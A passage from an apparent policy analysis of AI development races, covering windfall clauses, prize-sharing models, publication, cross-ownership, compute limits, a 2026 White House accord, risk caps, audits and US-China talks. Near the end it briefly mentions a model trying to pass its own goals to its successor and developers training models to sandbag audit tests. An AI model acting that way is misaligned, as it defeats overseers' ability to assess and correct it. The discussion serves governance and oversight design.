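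Signing should cost a company little because the profits are unlikely and distant, and the company could gain goodwill from its staff, the public and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law would let directors sign, since courts give them wide discretion over charitable giving that could plausibly help the business. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. It finds that firms would gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and would join more often when the race was more dangerous.

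Collecting the money would be harder. A winner could move its profits to a company that never signed, or report little profit by spending on growth. If a superhuman system made its owner powerful enough to defy a government, courts might be unable to enforce the clause. The signatories could also agree to weaken the clause long before it applied. OpenAI's cap was part of its investors' contracts, and the company removed it once the investors wanted different terms.

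### Paying the loser

Under the Windfall Clause, the winning developer would pay the public, so a losing developer would get no more than anyone else. The clause therefore makes winning less valuable but does little to make losing less bad. It would need different terms to give the second player part of the prize, which is what Tan cites it for.

To see what such terms could do, let S be the share of the prize that goes to the loser. In Tan's model, the two players can then expect

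leader: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I

follower: (1 − p)SV − pD

The shared disaster still cancels out, and going first is better if

V > I / [(1 − p)(1 − 2S)]

S counts twice because each dollar moved from the winner to the loser lowers the winner's payoff by a dollar and raises the loser's by the same amount. The table again uses a 20 percent risk, a deployment cost of 1 and a loss of 100 for each player.

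| Loser's share | Prize above which a player goes first | Prize above which the leader expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 35 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 45% | 12.5 | 47.7 |
| 48.8% | 51.25 | 51.25 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough | 52.5 |

Giving the loser as much as a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5. It also makes the gamble worse for the leader, so the range in which players race at an expected loss widens from 25 to 32.5. This range disappears only when the loser gets 20/41 of the prize, or about 49 percent. Players then go first only if the two of them together would gain.

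Giving the public a share of the prize works even less well in this model. If the public received a quarter of the prize and neither player valued that money, the threshold would rise to only 1.67. The public would have to receive 97.6 percent for the threshold to reach 51.25.

The steepness comes partly from Tan's assumption that a player either goes first or doesn't. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams can be a little more or less careful, moderate sharing helps more. The next table shows the probability of disaster in that model when the winner gives away part of the prize. It assumes five teams that don't know anyone's capability, a prize ten times the private loss, and capability that matters twice as much as cutting corners (μ = 2).

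| Part given away | Split equally among the losers | Paid to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 56% |
| 25% | 51% | 55% |
| 50% | 36% | 52% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% |

If the losing teams shared about two thirds of the prize, every team would take full precautions. Giving the same amount to the public instead would leave the risk close to 50 percent.

The version that does the most for safety is also the hardest to defend politically, because voters who might accept a tax on the winner would have less reason to support a law that gives trillions of dollars to its competitors. Generous payments for losing would also attract companies that never expected to win, and someone would have to decide which companies had come close enough to deserve a share.

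Sharing between companies also leaves out the losses to everyone else. Suppose two firms each face a $200 billion investment, a $100 billion private loss and a 20 percent risk. Because they have so little to lose, a loser's share of only 8.3 percent would align their choices with their joint interest. But this would raise the prize above which they rush only from $250 billion to $300 billion. To keep them from rushing for a $10 trillion prize, the loser's share would have to be almost half.

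Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with monitoring, because giving the loser a share would weaken the temptation to sprint at the end of a monitored race.

### Publishing the research

Developers could also share what they know. In Gan's model, three labs that published all their capability findings at once would slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6 percent.

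Publication does this by removing two incentives. The first is the advantage of speed. A lab's discoveries help its rivals as much as itself, so working faster no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. The second is the hazard externality. Each of the three labs still counts only a third of the danger, but because they all work from the same findings, one lab's extra research brings everyone forward by only a third as much as if all three had done it. The lab therefore gets a third of the time saving for a third of the danger, which is the same trade-off the industry faces as a whole.

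Gan describes this as an ideal that real publication would fall short of. A delay in publishing would give the lab that made the findings a head start. With the model's numbers, a lab three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 38.5 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33.3 percent if it had no lead. Labs could also do their best research in secret, and publishing alone would not catch them. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would get the findings too.

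A more basic objection is that publication could spread dangerous abilities. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce how much it published. In Gan's model, catastrophe happens when one of the three labs loses control of its system, so the model omits what terrorists might do with a published method and the risk from dozens of new developers who could suddenly build a similar system. Labs could limit this danger by sharing findings only with each other, but they would then need excellent security and some way to deal with foreign competitors.

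Publishing safety findings is much less risky, but it isn't a substitute, because the labs in Gan's model would offset part of the safety gain by racing faster.

### Owning part of a rival

Two developers could share the prize without a special contract by buying stock in each other. If each owned 25 percent of the other, the loser would receive a quarter of the winner's gain, as in the second row of Tan's table. Each would need to own almost half of the other for the winner and loser to gain about the same amount.

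A stake held by only one company in the other does less to discourage racing than stakes held by both. Microsoft develops its own AI models and held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring. If the two companies were the players in Tan's model, Microsoft's threshold for going first would rise from 1.25 to about 1.7, because it would gain something if OpenAI won. OpenAI's threshold wouldn't change, because it would have no claim on Microsoft's winnings.

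Outside investors can own shares in all the competitors. A pension fund with equal stakes in three developers gains the same whichever one wins and would lose money if a race destroyed all three, so it ought to favor a slower pace. But such investors rarely control these companies. Founders and managers usually have most of their wealth in their own company, and a manager who held back and lost the race wouldn't expect a bonus.

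A joint project would go further than shared ownership by combining the leading developers' researchers and computers in one organization. This would end the race between its members, though they would need to stop one another from keeping their best ideas for a private effort. The members would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders, and developers who stayed out could keep racing. The project would also give one organization control of the most powerful AI in the world. A government could force developers to merge, but that would be a binding limit on the industry rather than a bargain among developers.

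Competition law makes it harder to cap or share the prize, for good reasons. Companies that own stakes in one another also have less reason to compete on price, so customers might pay more for AI that was no safer. American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition, rather than banning them outright. Gan would treat an agreement about research speed or safety differently from one about prices, but adds that the model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

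### Prizes that money rules don't reach

All these schemes divide money, but the winner might care more about power. Tan expects the first superhuman system to give its owner military and political dominance, and a share of the profits wouldn't give a losing state its power back. Altman has compared this temptation to Tolkien's ring, and according to Euronews, he said that the only solution was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". Broad sharing would address power more directly than a profit cap does, but the winner would have to hand over abilities it could have kept.

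Fame is also hard to share. Only one team can be the first to build a superhuman system, and a scientist might value being first more than a second billion dollars.

Suppose power and fame are worth F to the winner and nothing to the loser. If the players split the money equally, it no longer affects whether a player wants to go first, and a player goes first if (1 − p)F is greater than I. With Tan's numbers, this holds when F is above 1.25, so an equal split of the money would fail to stop the race even if power and fame were worth only slightly more than the cost of deployment.

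A developer may also race because it thinks its rival is more dangerous. If its saviour premium is larger than the cost of deployment, it will deploy first even if the public takes the entire prize.

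## Binding limits on how fast developers go

A binding limit can stop even a developer that would race if there were no money in it, because the limit doesn't depend on changing the developer's mind. It works however large the prize is, as long as the government can enforce it.

A larger prize does make enforcement harder, because it raises the reward for cheating. Suppose a secret project would add G to a developer's expected winnings if nobody discovered it. Inspectors have a probability d of discovering it in time to stop it, and the developer would then lose a penalty, F. Cheating has negative expected value if

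d > G/(G + F)

The table shows how likely discovery has to be. The larger penalty would take the full value of a company worth as much as Anthropic was after its first days of trading.

| Gain from cheating, G | Penalty of $100 billion | Penalty of $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 7% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 43% |
| $10 trillion | 99% | 88% |

The middle column matches the earlier table of risk thresholds because the penalty now plays the same role as the private loss. A government can't collect an $80 trillion risk charge from a company worth $1.3 trillion, but it can make discovery more likely by sending more inspectors, and it can threaten managers with prison.

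### What one careful lab can achieve

Gan calculates how much safer the world would be if one of three labs slowed down alone, and how much safer if a common rule slowed all three. If no lab slows down, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
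|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the drop from 75 to 57 percent comes from the careful lab itself. It was causing a third of the danger, so the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if its rivals didn't react.

The two rivals slow down a little. With the careful lab years behind, each has almost an even chance of the prize instead of one in three, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, a month of speed is then worth about 2.5 percent of a rival's stake, down from 2.75 percent. But they are still racing each other, and each still counts only a third of the danger its research adds.

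When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals can speed up. The prize becomes easier for them to win, which encourages them to hurry, but they also have more to lose, which encourages care. With three labs, the incentive for care is stronger only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's existing business.

Restraint lowers the careful lab's chance of winning the prize to about 1 percent and its expected payoff by about a fifth, even though the lab is more likely to survive. If all three labs followed the rule, each could expect more than three times the payoff it gets from racing.

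A joint promise to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay by all three labs would reduce the danger by only 0.25 percent, and each lab counts a third of the part it controls. A lab that breaks its promise gains 2.75 percent by going a month faster, or 33 times as much.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about what a single firm can achieve. In their model, competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, and this can leave every firm better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026). In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab shows strong restraint, but not nearly enough to replace a common rule.

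### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind. That day, Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

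The accord fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the results and makes sure the company acts on them.

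The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast developers go. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The Trump administration wants to promote American AI and has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favor of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that officials promise to enforce existing laws strictly. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and one of the signatories, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super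 Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

A voluntary agreement can also start sooner than a law. Officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim for its board committee to have met. A new government task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

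The audits will be only as good as the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Her company sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk only by making labs do more or better safety work. If audits raised each lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

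That 21-point reduction would still be very valuable, but the accord doesn't require companies to spend any particular amount on safety. Gan's conclusion about speed also follows partly from how the model represents the accord. In practice, a board committee might postpone a release until engineers fixed a fault that an auditor had found. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well the audits and oversight work. Making the four layers compulsory would help with enforcement, but each company could still choose its own pace.

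### A cap on risk

A government could limit the danger directly instead of limiting how fast developers go. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a regime based on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

Several independent assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and forbid any company from exceeding a set level of risk.

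Gan took the 18-month critical period and its 75 percent risk at full speed from the proposal's example. In that example, the regime reduces the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The 40 percent, like the other figures, is a judgment, which the project gives "for the sake of example".

Gan's results don't independently confirm this assumption, because Gan's model also uses it as an input. The model's estimate of how quickly safety research reduces risk comes from assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If a year of safety research would achieve less than that, Gan's common rule would achieve less too.

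With three companies, the example allows each of them a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. Over 17 months, that adds up to

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 40 percent

With five companies, the same monthly limit would allow a 57 percent risk, so a government would have to lower each company's limit as the number of companies grew. The project itself calls 1 percent enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

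A cap on risk has an advantage over a limit on speed because it rewards any method that makes AI safer. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor could stay under the cap by withdrawing that model, or by choosing a design that costs more to run but is easier to understand. A speed limit would not reward either choice. According to the project, limiting research to a fixed share of computing power also gains most of its extra time early, when systems are weaker and the time is worth less.

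A monthly cap on risk is vulnerable because it depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. If an assessor estimates the monthly risk at 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent, the company passes easily. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. The cap might also give companies too little reason to fund research whose benefits come only in the long run.

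The project therefore suggests starting with simpler rules. A government could require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly everything they produced with the safety share. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it and give its competitors nearly all the results.

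### Fewer firms and a public developer

A government could also change the conditions of the race without directly limiting how fast developers go. It might allow mergers or license only a few developers, because a race with fewer firms is safer in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Restricting chips or other resources could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are in it. In the model, giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI. Below a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has positive expected value for each firm, and a firm with more resources puts more into both safety and speed. Cutting resources then raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster once it arrives. Above that number, firms race only because the others do, and cutting resources lowers that risk.

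In the simpler race model described earlier, a larger prize raised this cutoff. If the full model behaves similarly, a larger prize makes chip restrictions more likely to backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and speed.

The model also supports the case for a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could reach AGI more safely and encourage private firms to be more careful. But it would have to stay cautious under pressure, and a government that feared losing to China might order its developer to hurry.

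### Checking that developers comply

Large training runs need huge numbers of chips, which are easier to monitor than ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that data centres report how their computers are used and that developers get approval in advance. An international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, would certify each country's rules. Countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips.

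The number of companies to inspect is small. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems.

Inspectors would still have to look for ways around the rules. A company that had to serve outside customers could hire another firm to generate training data with its models, then buy the data back. It could also stockpile data during a pause and use it afterwards. The AI Futures Project proposes banning training on customers' data or AI-generated data from outside the company, protecting employees who report violations, and placing auditors inside companies.

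The auditors would also need to test unreleased systems, because secret progress lets a developer build a lead before its rivals can respond. A developer might train a model to do badly on these tests. Auditors could check for this by giving the model a little extra training on the tested tasks, which may reveal hidden abilities.

Another of the project's proposals would bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. Companies would then often release a model to the public before using it to build its successors, the reverse of the usual order.

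If a limit on capability research collapses suddenly, the race that follows could be faster than the one it stopped, because companies may have kept buying chips while the limit was in force. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, companies would have 16 times as much after two years.

### Competition law and new legislation

Competition law might forbid a private agreement to slow down. It could even be a problem for the accord, because its signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards". A common rule would move computing power from research to customers, who would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't show whether customers would gain overall.

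A government order would avoid this problem. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation, although some of the project's proposals might need approval from Congress.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog was much less optimistic, arguing that nobody has used the existing laws to slow a technology and that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more. Writing a new regulation often takes 12 to 24 months, and a judge could then suspend it. If the most dangerous period lasts only 18 months, a regulation begun when that period starts might arrive too late.

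In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, OpenAI says that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, by contrast, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

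### The United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this understanding.

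None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could help prevent misunderstandings, and regular talks might make later inspections easier to arrange. But a limit would need much stronger checks than an incident channel does, because each government could hide data centres from the other or interfere with monitoring equipment.

Without an agreement with China, an American limit could last only until China caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models. In Gan's model, a common rule that adds only a year still leaves a 47 percent risk, so the safest version of the limit depends on China's agreement.

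Critics say that an American moratorium would hand over the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote this argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The institute points out that the head of China's Alibaba announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence. *Radical Optionality* also warns that strict rules could push development into countries with less oversight.

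The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. It also doubts that American companies can stop a determined state from stealing their models, so racing might give China a superhuman system shortly after an American company built one. A slower pace could preserve the lead if companies used the time to improve their security. The reply is plausible, but it depends on good intelligence about Chinese progress and on being able to speed up again in time.

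### Incumbents, power and lost time

Limits could mainly protect the leading firms, as some critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn, but this depends on the kind of limit. If no company may exceed a certain level of capability, smaller companies can catch up while the leaders wait. If every company may use 5 percent of its computing power for capability research, the largest keeps its advantage because its 5 percent is more than a smaller rival's. Licensing only a few developers makes the race safer in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, but it protects incumbents most directly, so it is also the easiest policy for them to exploit.

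Limits also give power to whoever enforces them. Officials who decide which company is safe enough can favor their friends, and this is hard to prove when the decision rests on an assessor's opinion. Limits on computing power leave less room for favoritism because they can apply the same percentage to every company, and they leave clearer evidence if an official lets one company break them. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power, since the winner might control a system that nobody else could challenge. Courts and voters have more influence over a regulator than they would over such a winner.

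The most serious drawback of a binding limit is delay. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, about one in ten would die during the 51 months that Gan's common rule adds, including some whom better medicine could have saved. But the rule raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 to 94 percent. If racing carried a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the rule would add about 30 months, during which about 6 percent of people would die, and would cut the risk by 21 points. In both cases, waiting gives people alive today a better chance of living to see a safe superhuman system. If racing were already nearly safe, or safety research achieved little, the same delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

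Under the rule that reserves 70 percent of computing power for customers, companies could keep selling their current models during the delay, including to hospitals and laboratories. The revenue would help pay for the delay.
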